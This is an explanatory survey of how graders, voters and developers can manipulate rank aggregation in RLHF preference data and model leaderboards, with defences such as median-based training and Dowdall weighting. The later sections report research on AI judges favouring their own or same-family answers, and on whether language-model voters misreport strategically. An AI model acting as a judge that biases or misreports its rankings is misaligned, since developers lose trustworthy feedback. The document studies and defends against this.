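A developer who builds preference pairs often uses more of the combined order than the winner, and a grader may care about the rest of it too. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (Lederer, 2026) assumes that voters prefer combined orders that agree with their own ranking on more pairs. For example, if a voter's true ranking is (a, b, c), they prefer (b, a, c), which reverses one pair, to (c, a, b), which reverses two.

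The main theorem concerns rules that treat all voters alike and that rank x above y whenever every voter does. No such rule is strategyproof with at least five alternatives and an even number of voters, or with four alternatives and a number of voters divisible by four.

A computer proved the two smallest cases. For five alternatives and two voters, the program used a true-or-false variable for each combination of a profile and an order that the rule might return. Its conditions required exactly one order for each profile and ruled out any pair of choices that would let a voter gain by changing one profile into the other. There were about 228,000 variables and 59 million conditions, and a solver showed in less than a minute that the conditions couldn't all hold. The human-readable proof runs to more than 20 pages, so a separate proof-checking program verified the theorem. Larger cases follow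 by adding alternatives that everyone ranks at the bottom in the same order, or by copying every voter the same number of times.

The theorem doesn't cover five graders and four responses, and a computer search found rules for that case that meet all its conditions. But these rules can't always return the majority order when one exists, because Lederer also shows that no strategyproof rule can do so with four responses and at least three graders. The Kemeny rule always returns that order when it exists, so graders can manipulate it.

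In one of Lederer's examples, which is the same size as the running example, five voters submit the rankings abcd, cdab, dbac, bcda and adcb. The Kemeny order is dabc, which agrees with the fourth voter's ranking on two of the six pairs. If that voter swaps b and c, three orders tie for the fewest disagreements. One of them, cdab, agrees with the voter's true ranking on three pairs, but the other two agree on only one, so the voter gains only if the tie-break selects cdab.

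With three alternatives, the Kemeny rule is strategyproof in this sense, given a suitable way of breaking ties. This might appeal to a developer who asks graders to rank three responses and uses the whole order. It doesn't help against graders who care only about the winner, because the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem already applies to three alternatives.

Since nearly every rule is manipulable, Lederer also measures how much a voter can gain. A voter's utility is the number of pairs on which the combined order agrees with their true ranking. The *incentive ratio* is the largest ratio of a voter's utility after misreporting to their utility when honest, over all profiles with any number of voters. It is 1 for a strategyproof rule and infinite if a voter whose utility is zero when honest can gain by misreporting.

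For every positional rule with three or more alternatives, the ratio is infinite. Suppose a grader's true ranking is A, B, C, D and the combined order is the reverse, with D and C tied for first and the tie broken in favour of D. The grader can break the tie by ranking C first. The combined order then puts C above D, as the grader's true ranking does, and their utility goes from zero to one. The grader is compromising on a response they don't like much. The proof uses the same idea for most weights, but uses burying for rules that give every place except the last the same number of points.

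An infinite ratio therefore needn't mean a large gain. Under plurality with m responses, a grader can gain at most m − 2 pairs, or two pairs when there are four responses. Under Borda the gain can be much larger. If nine responses all have the same score and ties are broken against a grader, that grader can go from agreeing with the combined order on none of the 36 pairs to agreeing on 16. However, an exact tie between nine responses is unlikely.

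Under the Kemeny rule, a grader cannot change the result by misreporting if the combined order is the exact reverse of their ranking. Their honest report already disagrees with that order on every pair, so changing k pairs in the report lowers that order's total disagreement by k and lowers no other order's total by more than k. The ratio is therefore finite, but with nine responses it is still between 27 and 36. A grader who agrees with the combined order on one pair may thus be able to raise this to 27 pairs by misreporting.

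Lederer finds a lower ratio, m − 2, for the *Minimal Compromise rule*, which orders alternatives by the worst place any voter gives them. No rule has a lower ratio among those that score each alternative by how often it appears in each place and respect unanimous preferences. On the five-grader profile, the Minimal Compromise rule puts B first because nobody ranks B below second. C comes next, followed by A and D, which are tied.

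But one grader can easily change the winner. If grader 5 reports C, D, A, B, then B, like A and D, has been ranked last by a grader, and C wins. C is grader 5's favourite, although the other four graders all prefer B to C. If ties are broken alphabetically, grader 5 agrees with the combined order on four pairs before and after the misreport, so it doesn't count as a gain in Lederer's terms. A developer who uses only the top response should therefore not choose a rule for its low incentive ratio.

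### Sabotage in rankings built from groups

Individuals may have a reason to cheat when a rule ranks them by their groups' performance. In *Social Ranking Manipulability for the CP-Majority, Banzhaf and Lexicographic Excellence Solutions*, Allouche, Escoffier and colleagues assume that an individual can make any of their own groups do worse, but can't improve a group or affect groups they don't belong to.

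In one of their examples, a manager has two bonuses for three employees and ranks the teams they can form. From best to worst, the teams are {1, 2, 3}, {1, 3}, {1}, {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {2}, and employee 3 alone is no better than an empty team. The manager scores the employees with an ordinal version of the Banzhaf value, which gives an employee a point for each team they would improve by joining and subtracts one for each team they would make worse. Employee 1 scores 4, employee 3 scores 3 and employee 2 scores 2. If employee 2 then sabotages the team {2, 3} so that it does worse than employee 2 alone, employee 3's score falls to 1. Employee 2 still scores 2 and gets the second bonus.

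Two majority-based rules have the same weakness. Both compare individuals i and j by counting how many groups do better with i than with j, and how many do better with j. One, modelled on the Copeland rule, then ranks individuals by how many others they beat. The other, modelled on the Kramer–Simpson rule, ranks them by their worst defeat.

*Lexicographic excellence* is the only one of the four rules that resists sabotage. It ranks individuals by how many of the best groups they belong to and breaks ties with each next-best set of groups in turn, much like a medal table. An individual who weakens one of their own groups loses as much credit as any rival in it, and rivals outside it lose nothing. Allouche and colleagues acknowledge that the rule uses little of the available information, because the best groups nearly always decide the order.

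They also simulated 1,000 random rankings of groups for each number of individuals up to five. With five individuals, somebody could gain in every ranking under the Kramer–Simpson version, in about 90% under the Banzhaf version and in about 40% under the Copeland version. Somebody could probably gain less often in real rankings, because good individuals tend to make most groups better.

Finding a successful sabotage is NP-hard for all three rules, so no known method is fast in every case. This does little to protect a small panel, since standard optimisation methods were fast enough for the simulations. Procaccia cites several studies suggesting that manipulating ordinary voting rules is usually easy in practice, even where the worst case is hard.

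When a developer values data by semivalue, contributors face a similar temptation, because a contributor can lower a rival's contribution by submitting data that clashes with the rival's. Acting on it is harder for a contributor than for an employee, who can work badly in one team and well in another, because a contributor submits one dataset and any flaw in it affects every coalition the contributor belongs to.

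### Training on strategic feedback

In RLHF, a grader may care about how the trained model behaves rather than which response wins on one prompt. Kleine Buening and colleagues study k graders who each compare n fixed pairs of responses. A response has several measurable features, and each grader's reward for it is a weighted sum of them. An honest grader chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model with their true weights, while a strategic grader picks false weights and answers as if those were their own. The developer wants the model with the highest average reward across graders.

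Their simplest example has two graders and two responses. Grader 1 cares only about the first feature and grader 2 only about the second, so their weights are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Response a has feature values of (1/2, 1/2) and response b has (3/4, 0). If both graders report honestly, a has the higher average reward, at 0.5 against 0.375. If grader 1 instead reports weights of (1, −1), the average reward of a appears to be 0.25, and the developer trains the model to give b. Grader 1's true reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while grader 2's falls from 0.5 to 0. The false report is a form of burying, since grader 1 pretends to dislike a feature that only grader 2 cares about.

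Under one existing method, a single strategic grader can provably reduce the average reward almost to zero in the worst case, even though a much better model was available. The grader does this by exaggerating their preference about a feature that doesn't matter to anyone.

Strategyproof training isn't a good solution either. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k graders, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best possible average reward, or one fifth with five graders. Any such method can be turned into a strategyproof voting rule, which by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem must either follow one grader or choose between two fixed responses. In the first case, all the other graders may want something different, and in the second, both responses may be nearly worthless to everybody. The limit holds even when the developer knows the reported weights exactly,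 so more data doesn't help. This is a worst-case result, and a strategyproof method could do much better with graders who mostly agree.

They therefore propose a method that is only approximately strategyproof, called *Pessimistic Median of MLEs* (maximum likelihood estimates). It has four steps:

1. Fit a separate Bradley–Terry model to each grader's comparisons to estimate that grader's weights.
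2. Work out a range of weights that is consistent with each grader's data.
3. For each feature, take the median weight across graders, allowing each grader's weights to vary within their range.
4. Train the model that does best under the least favourable of these medians.

The median limits the effect of exaggeration. Suppose three graders give a feature weights of −1, 0.2 and 0.8. If the third claims a weight of 5, the average rises from 0 to 1.4, but the median stays at 0.2. The third grader can move the median only by claiming a weight below 0.2, which lowers it further from their own 0.8.

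This argument treats each feature separately, so the method must assume that the features can vary independently, meaning that some version of the model can produce any combination of feature levels within certain limits. The two-response example doesn't meet this assumption, because b has more of the first feature only by having less of the second. Real responses often involve similar trade-offs. For instance, a response can't be both very short and very detailed, so a grader might gain by misreporting their view of one feature to influence the other.

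Where the assumption holds, a grader's possible gain from misreporting is at most proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons from each grader. The developer therefore needs four times as many comparisons to halve this limit. The comparisons also have to cover every way the model might behave, because a strategic grader could push it towards any of them. Ordinary guarantees require good coverage only of the best behaviour.

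The loss in average reward has an upper limit with two parts. One is proportional to √(d/k) and reflects the difference between the median and the average. Adding graders reduces it, but with five graders and a realistic number of features it is barely informative. The other is proportional to k√(d/n) and comes from errors in the estimated weights. If the developer doubles the number of graders, each grader has to make four times as many comparisons to keep this part from growing, or eight times as many in total. This part remains even if all the graders want the same thing.

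The first part can shrink to zero only if the median and average of the graders' weights converge as the panel grows, which doesn't happen in every population. If 60% of graders give a feature a weight of 1 and 40% give it −4, the median is 1 but the average is −1, however many graders there are. The median then favours a majority with a mild preference over a minority with a strong one, so the protection against exaggeration also removes the influence of people who honestly feel strongly. This could happen in the running example if A offends graders 4 and 5.

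### Lotteries, pairs and secrecy

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't cover rules that use chance. Procaccia describes a strategyproof lottery for any positional rule. The developer picks one grader at random, then picks a response with probability proportional to the points that grader gives it. Once the grader has been picked, the other graders' rankings don't matter, and misreporting can only move probability from responses the grader likes more to responses they like less. Overall, each response wins with probability proportional to its total score.

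With Borda points on the five-grader profile, the lottery picks B 37% of the time, A 30%, C 27% and D 7%. The winner's expected Borda score is 9, compared with 11 for B, and the developer sometimes trains on D, which every grader ranks below B and C.

In the worst case the loss is larger. When there are many responses, the lottery guarantees only slightly more than half the top Borda score, and picking a response at random, ignoring the rankings, guarantees half. Procaccia proves that no strategyproof lottery does substantially better. This follows from Gibbard's 1977 theorem that every strategyproof lottery is a random mixture of rules that each either use one voter's ranking or choose between two fixed alternatives.

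Another of Procaccia's lotteries picks two responses at random and lets the majority choose between them. On the five-grader profile, A wins half the time, B a third and C a sixth, and D never wins. The lottery also gives the developer a rejected response, so it is a natural way to build a preference pair.

However, the guarantee covers only a single choice, and a model learns from thousands. A grader who wants the model to give answers like A can report that D is better than B. If the developer draws that pair and the majority agrees, training makes answers like B less likely, which can make answers like A more likely. Sampling only two responses per prompt has the same limitation and yields only one comparison each time. Some researchers have designed payments that reward honest feedback, but Kleine Buening and colleagues consider these impractical in many real applications.

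The easiest protection is to hide graders' rankings from one another. Lederer points out that a manipulator has to learn about the other rankings and then work out a report that succeeds, which may not be worth the effort for a small gain. In the Borda example, two graders who bury B get A or C depending on where they put D, so they need to know enough about the other rankings to choose D's position.

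Under a positional rule, a grader who knows nothing about the other rankings can't do better than report honestly. If every response seems equally likely to be strong, a response's chance of winning depends only on the points the grader gives it, so the grader does best by giving the most points to their favourite, the next most to their second choice, and so on.

Graders can often guess the main rival by reading the responses, and they learn more if they see which responses the developer chose on earlier prompts. Secrecy also doesn't stop graders who coordinate in private. When the disagreement comes from error, secrecy keeps graders from pointing out mistakes that the others have missed, because they can't see each other's rankings.

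## Manipulation measured on leaderboards and with model graders

Most measurements of manipulation come from leaderboards, which rank whole models, rather than from rankings of single responses used for training. The best-known leaderboard is Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), where users submit prompts and vote between the answers of two anonymous models. Arena fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes and ranks the models by score. Since Bradley–Terry scores tend to follow the Borda count, we expect Arena to share Borda's weaknesses.

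### Simulated attacks on a public leaderboard

In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) simulated manipulation of the Arena leaderboard using a public dataset of over 100,000 votes on 55 models. They took each model in turn as the target, added false votes, extra models or extra prompts to the data, and recalculated the ranking.

With up to 10,000 false votes, about a tenth of the total, targets rose by as many as 20 places, and 23 of the 55 models could rise by more than ten. For many models, a rise of two or three places took fewer than 2,000 false votes, or under 2%. Some of the false votes were on pairs that didn't include the target. These votes work like burying. Under Borda, a vote for C over B lowers B's total, which helps the target, A.

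Adding ten copies of another model raised target models by up to 15 places (from 19th to 4th), although most gains were between one and seven places. Borda counts wins over every opponent, so a model benefits from extra opponents that it beats more often than its rivals do. In the five-grader profile, D helped B against A in the same way.

The third method was to add comparisons on prompts that suit the target, which also raised models by up to 15 places. One model rose from 33rd to 18th when all the added prompts were in a language it handled relatively well. This method works even if everyone votes honestly. Borda gives every comparison the same weight, so people who choose many of the prompts strongly influence what the average measures.

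Adding copies and then prompts raised one model by 45 places, but only nine models rose by more than ten places under this combined method. Across all the methods, models with many rivals just above them tended to be easier to raise, because a small change in score took them past several rivals at once.

Fleisig and colleagues also found that the mix of models on a leaderboard affects rankings even without manipulation. Including or excluding one developer's family of models could move an unrelated model by up to four places relative to the rest. Part of this was noise, since removing the same number of randomly chosen votes also moved models.

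All of these results come from stored votes, because Fleisig and colleagues chose not to interfere with a live leaderboard. The results for false votes also assume that the voter knows which models are being compared. In their tests, the number of false votes needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset. Arena's main text leaderboard has more than 5 million votes, so if that pattern continues to hold, the 2% needed would be about 100,000 votes. Some of Arena's specialised leaderboards are closer in size to the dataset they used.

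When two models are almost tied, very few votes can decide which ranks higher. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) shows that removing a well-chosen 0.003% of the votes could change which model came first on Chatbot Arena. Rankings from MT-bench, which uses expert graders and carefully written prompts, were notably more robust. Overall, rankings based on model judges were no more or less sensitive than those based on human votes.

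### Submitting the same model twice

A developer can also gain from entering copies of its own model, because each copy gets its own random set of votes and the developer benefits from whichever copy is luckiest. This effect does not depend on Borda. In *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that copies can help even if all voters share the same preferences and the Bradley–Terry model describes them perfectly. For example, if two developers have equally good models, each has a 1/2 chance of coming first, but if one of them enters its model twice, its chance rises to 2/3.

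Luck affects rankings on Arena because a pair of models typically gets only tens to hundreds of votes and the top models are close together. When Hays and colleagues were writing, the first-ranked model beat the twentieth only 58% of the time. They describe an earlier experiment in which researchers submitted two identical copies of a model to Arena, and one finished several places above the other although the confidence intervals for their scores overlapped.

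Their remedy, *You-Rank-We-Rank*, requires developers to rank their own models. If the votes contradict a developer's ranking, all the models involved get the lowest of their scores. Suppose a developer enters two copies of a model and ranks copy 1 above copy 2. If copy 2 scores higher by chance, it drops to copy 1's score. The developer's best score is therefore always copy 1's, as it would have been without the second copy. Entering copies can still affect the other models' scores, but a developer who does anything other than enter each model once can gain at most an amount proportional to 1/√s, where s is the number of votes per pair.

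This guarantee assumes that voters agree apart from random noise. If they did, copies of other developers' models would hardly matter either. But Fleisig and colleagues found that such copies can matter a lot, which suggests that disagreement between voters, or differences between prompts, also needs a remedy.

### Safeguards for leaderboards

Fleisig and colleagues propose using the weights of the Dowdall rule to reduce the effect of added models. They first rank the models by head-to-head results, then count each win by the model in place r as 1/r of a win. A model in 19th place then gains little from beating extra copies of a weak opponent.

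A blend of three parts Dowdall weighting to one part ordinary weighting cut the largest gain from added copies to 8 places, from 15, but slightly raised the models' average best gain, from 2.74 places to 2.81. An even blend lowered both figures, to 10 and 2.63, and changed the original ranking less. Full Dowdall weighting cut the largest gain only to 12 and raised the average to 4.39. The method therefore prevents extreme jumps better than small ones.

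It also differs from a true Dowdall count, which would use each voter's own ranking. Arena voters compare too few models to provide one. Some evidence from elections suggests that the true rule is harder to manipulate than Borda. Fleisig and colleagues cite studies of Kiribati, which has used Borda, and Nauru, which uses Dowdall. Politicians in both countries tried strategic voting and nomination, but these seem to have been far less effective in Nauru.

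To discourage false votes, a leaderboard can require verified accounts, look for voters whose choices always help the same model, and limit how many comparisons a person can skip. A group that divides the false votes among its members, or a person who votes honestly most of the time, would be harder to catch. For skewed prompts, the proposal is to sort prompts into groups and give each group equal weight, which requires the leaderboard to decide what counts as a group. Grouping by language alone would not be enough, because choosing prompts by whether they involved skills such as mathematics or creativity raised models by up to 14 places, almost as much as choosing them by language.

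### Training on the test

Developers can also raise a model's rank by training it on the test questions. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer et al., 2026) treats each dataset in a benchmark as a voter that ranks the models by their scores. Training on a dataset moves the developer's model to the top of that voter's ranking and keeps the other models in the same order. In voting theory, this is a form of *shift bribery*, in which someone pays voters to move one candidate up. Finding the set of datasets that achieves the desired rank with the least effort is NP-hard under Borda, but standard software can solve the problem at the sizes that occur in practice.

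They calculated the smallest number of datasets that each model would need to train on to come first. They used MMLU, with 57 subjects and 22 models, and BIG-Bench Hard, with 24 reasoning tasks and 4,507 models. *Mean win rate* is the share of models that a model matches or beats on each dataset, averaged over datasets. It gives the same order as Borda if there are no ties. To come first under *pairwise majority*, a model must do at least as well as each rival on half the datasets.

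| Rule | MMLU: median number needed, of 57 | BIG-Bench Hard: median number needed, of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Pairwise majority | 29 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

Borda resisted manipulation so well because a typical model starts far behind the leader. Suppose the leader has a win rate of 95% and the developer's model has 50%. If the developer trains on k of 24 datasets, its model's win rate becomes (k + 0.5(24 − k))/24, which doesn't reach 95% until k is 22. Under pairwise majority, coming first on any 12 datasets is enough, however badly the model does on the others.

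For models already near the top, the result is less clear. On BIG-Bench Hard, 0.33% of models could come first by training on five or fewer tasks under pairwise majority, compared with 0.49% under mean win rate and about 1% under the other two rules. These models probably matter most, since a developer is more likely to cheat when a small improvement would be enough. The analysis assumes that training on a dataset gives a perfect score on it and does not affect scores on the others, which makes cheating look easier than it is.

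We can do the same calculation for graders if a model learns to produce responses that some of them rank first. To win the five-grader profile, D would have to move to the top of three rankings under Borda, but only two under plurality or the Shapley or Banzhaf weights. If two of graders 1 to 3 moved D to the top, it would have two first places and the other responses one each, so D would win under plurality even though every grader originally placed it below both B and C.

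Borda can do well here and still be weak on Arena because the manipulator has different powers in each case. A developer who trains on the test can only move its own model up. It can't bury a rival or add more opponents, the methods to which Borda is most vulnerable. *HELM*, a set of benchmarks that originally used mean win rate, switched to average scores for a 2025 version, partly because a model's mean win rate depends on which other models are included.

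### Two populations that look the same

Even with honest votes, pairwise comparisons can hide a large minority. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two populations of users who rank six models, a to f. In the first, 60% of users rank them a, b, c, d, e, f and the other 40% rank them in the reverse order. In the second, ten rankings are equally common, and all of them put a, b or c first and f fourth.

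For every pair of models, exactly 60% of users in each population prefer the alphabetically earlier one. A Bradley–Terry leaderboard therefore ranks the models a, b, c, d, e, f for both populations. If users try the top three, everyone in the second population finds their favourite, but 40% of the first population find only the three models they like least.

Haghtalab and colleagues propose that leaderboards satisfy *local stability*, which means that for each k, no more than 1/k of users prefer the same lower-ranked model to all of the top k. The top three in the first population fail this test, because 40% of users prefer f to all of them and the limit is a third. Moving f up to third place fixes this.

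Their method finds such a ranking by asking users follow-up questions. It picks a few models, checks which users they represent poorly, and picks the next ones to suit those users. The number of comparisons each user makes grows roughly in proportion to k. The guarantee is weak, though. For a single set of k models, the proven limit is about 16/k of users instead of 1/k, which has no force when k is 16 or less.

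The practical evidence is better. Haghtalab and colleagues used Arena data on 20 leading models to simulate users, with a typical ranking for each of 20 prompt categories. When users in each category had similar tastes, the Bradley–Terry ranking failed the test for the top four and top five models, while the new methods passed at every k. But the users were simulated, and the new methods have to choose their questions as they go, so a developer can't apply them to an existing preference dataset.

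Local stability also has limited use for preference pairs. If the developer keeps only one preferred response, k is 1 and the limit is 100% of users, so any response passes. It is more useful when a developer can keep several good responses to a prompt.

### Can language models vote strategically?

A model grader could in principle misreport its preferences as deliberately as a person. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) tests for this. A model receives its own true preferences, four other voters' ballots, the voting rule and the tie-breaking order. A program then tries every ballot the model could have submitted and records which would have elected a candidate the model preferred to the winner under an honest ballot. With five candidates, there are 120 possible rankings, or 32 possible sets of approved candidates.

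Under Borda with ties broken alphabetically, the program would find two successful ballots for grader 1 in the five-grader profile. Of the 24 possible rankings, these are the two that put A first and B last.

The planned test has 600 elections and frames the task in four ways, such as asking the model to vote honestly or to get the best result for itself. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues report no results for language models, so the question in their title is not yet answered. They report only how often a random ballot would succeed in the 300 elections where some misreport gives the voter a better result. *Instant-runoff voting*, one of the rules in the test, repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places and transfers its votes.

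| Rule | Random ballots that succeed | Average gain from the best ballot, in places |
|---|---|---|
| Instant-runoff | 29.9% | 1.32 |
| Plurality | 26.9% | 1.32 |
| Copeland | 21.7% | 1.25 |
| Approval | 18.7% | 1.10 |
| Borda | 12.8% | 1.32 |

Plurality's figure is high because only first place counts. With four candidates, a quarter of all rankings put any given candidate first, so a random ballot often has the right candidate there. Under Borda, the lower places have to be right too. The table doesn't show how often voters get an opportunity to misreport, because the test includes the same number of elections with that opportunity for each rule.

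It doesn't show which rules are hard for a model to manipulate either. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues cite a study by Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit, who trained over 100,000 neural networks to manipulate elections with limited information. Borda was comparatively easy for the networks to manipulate and instant-runoff comparatively hard, roughly the reverse of the order in the table. This may be because burying the strongest rival is a simple strategy that often works under Borda, while success under instant-runoff depends on the order of elimination.

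Developers shouldn't rely on a successful manipulation being hard to find. A model grader that can run code could check every ranking of nine responses in seconds if it knew the rule and the other rankings. Keeping these secret is a better defence, and it is easier with model graders than with people because developers control what the models see.

### Judges that favour their own answers

Researchers have measured model graders' bias towards their own work. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight recent models answered 620 questions from doctors and then ranked all eight answers to each question, without being told who wrote them. All eight models favoured their own answers, ranking them on average 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did. In simulated conversations with patients, the average gap was between 0.53 and 0.62 places.

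The bias doesn't look strategic. It fell slightly, by 0.09 places, when the researchers labelled each answer with its author, whereas a model trying to help itself should have found the labels useful. However, the models may have held back because the labels made favouritism obvious.

Judges may also favor answers from their own model family because the writing is familiar. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested four families of older open models, using judges that never assessed their own answers. A family's answers still got between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge of the same family than from other judges. Text from their own family was easier for judges to predict, and controlling for this reduced the estimated effect of family by 61%. This result is only a correlation, but it is consistent with judges favoring familiar writing.

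Awuni and colleagues also show that quality can be mistaken for bias. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for other families makes a family that writes good answers appear biased. In their data, this measure made Qwen look strongly biased and Yi almost neutral. When they instead compared different judges' support for the same family, Qwen and Yi were equally biased.

The size of self-preference varies. In *M-GATE* (2026), a translation benchmark, three models judged text that models had translated into another language and back into English. Judges scored their own model's work only 0.035 points higher than the other two judges did, on a scale where a good translation could get a 5. Most of the bias came from one judge. Deciding whether a text has kept its meaning may leave less room for taste than judging medical advice. But Ansari and colleagues found self-preference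 both with and without a set of marking criteria, so clear criteria don't necessarily remove it.

A bias of 1.22 places from one judge is worth 1.22 Borda points and would raise an answer's average place on an eight-judge panel by about 0.15. These advantages partly cancel out if every competing model is also a judge, but not if only some are. Awuni and colleagues found that changing the panel's membership altered 18.5% of pairwise results compared with a panel balanced between model families.

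Leaving out each model's ranking of its own response, as *LLMs Judge Themselves* did in one of its tests, removes the most direct form of the bias. But models could still favour related models or rank their strongest rivals unfairly low. A developer can avoid both problems by using judges from families that didn't produce any of the responses. When that isn't possible, hiding the names of the models that wrote the responses gives little protection, because judges showed the bias without seeing the names.

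### From leaderboards to training data

Findings about leaderboard manipulation apply only partly to training data, because the people involved have different motives. A high leaderboard rank can bring a developer customers and investment, and anyone can vote. Paid graders rarely have as strong a motive, unless they want the model to express a particular view. The risk is greater when developers train on public feedback or leaderboard votes, because manipulated responses then enter the training data.

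Anonymity doesn't hinder graders who want a model to favour certain opinions, because they only have to read the responses, whereas someone who wants to promote a model on Arena has to know which answer it wrote. But paid graders usually can't choose the prompts or add responses, which rules out two of the three methods that Fleisig and colleagues tested. The developer makes those choices and can still skew the result by accident.

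A model on Arena also takes part in thousands or tens of thousands of comparisons, while a response in a training dataset may be ranked by only one grader. If there is only one grader, a false ranking can decide every preference pair from the prompt, whatever the rule. With five graders, each provides 20% of the rankings, ten times the 2% share of false votes that moved many models by two or three places.

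However, deciding the outcome on one prompt has little effect on a trained model. To change the model's behaviour, a grader would have to misreport in the same direction on many prompts, and the training data would also include other graders' honest rankings. A grader's influence therefore depends mainly on their share of the rankings relevant to that behaviour. This share could be tiny for something common, such as politeness, but large for a specialised topic that the developer gives to one or two experts.
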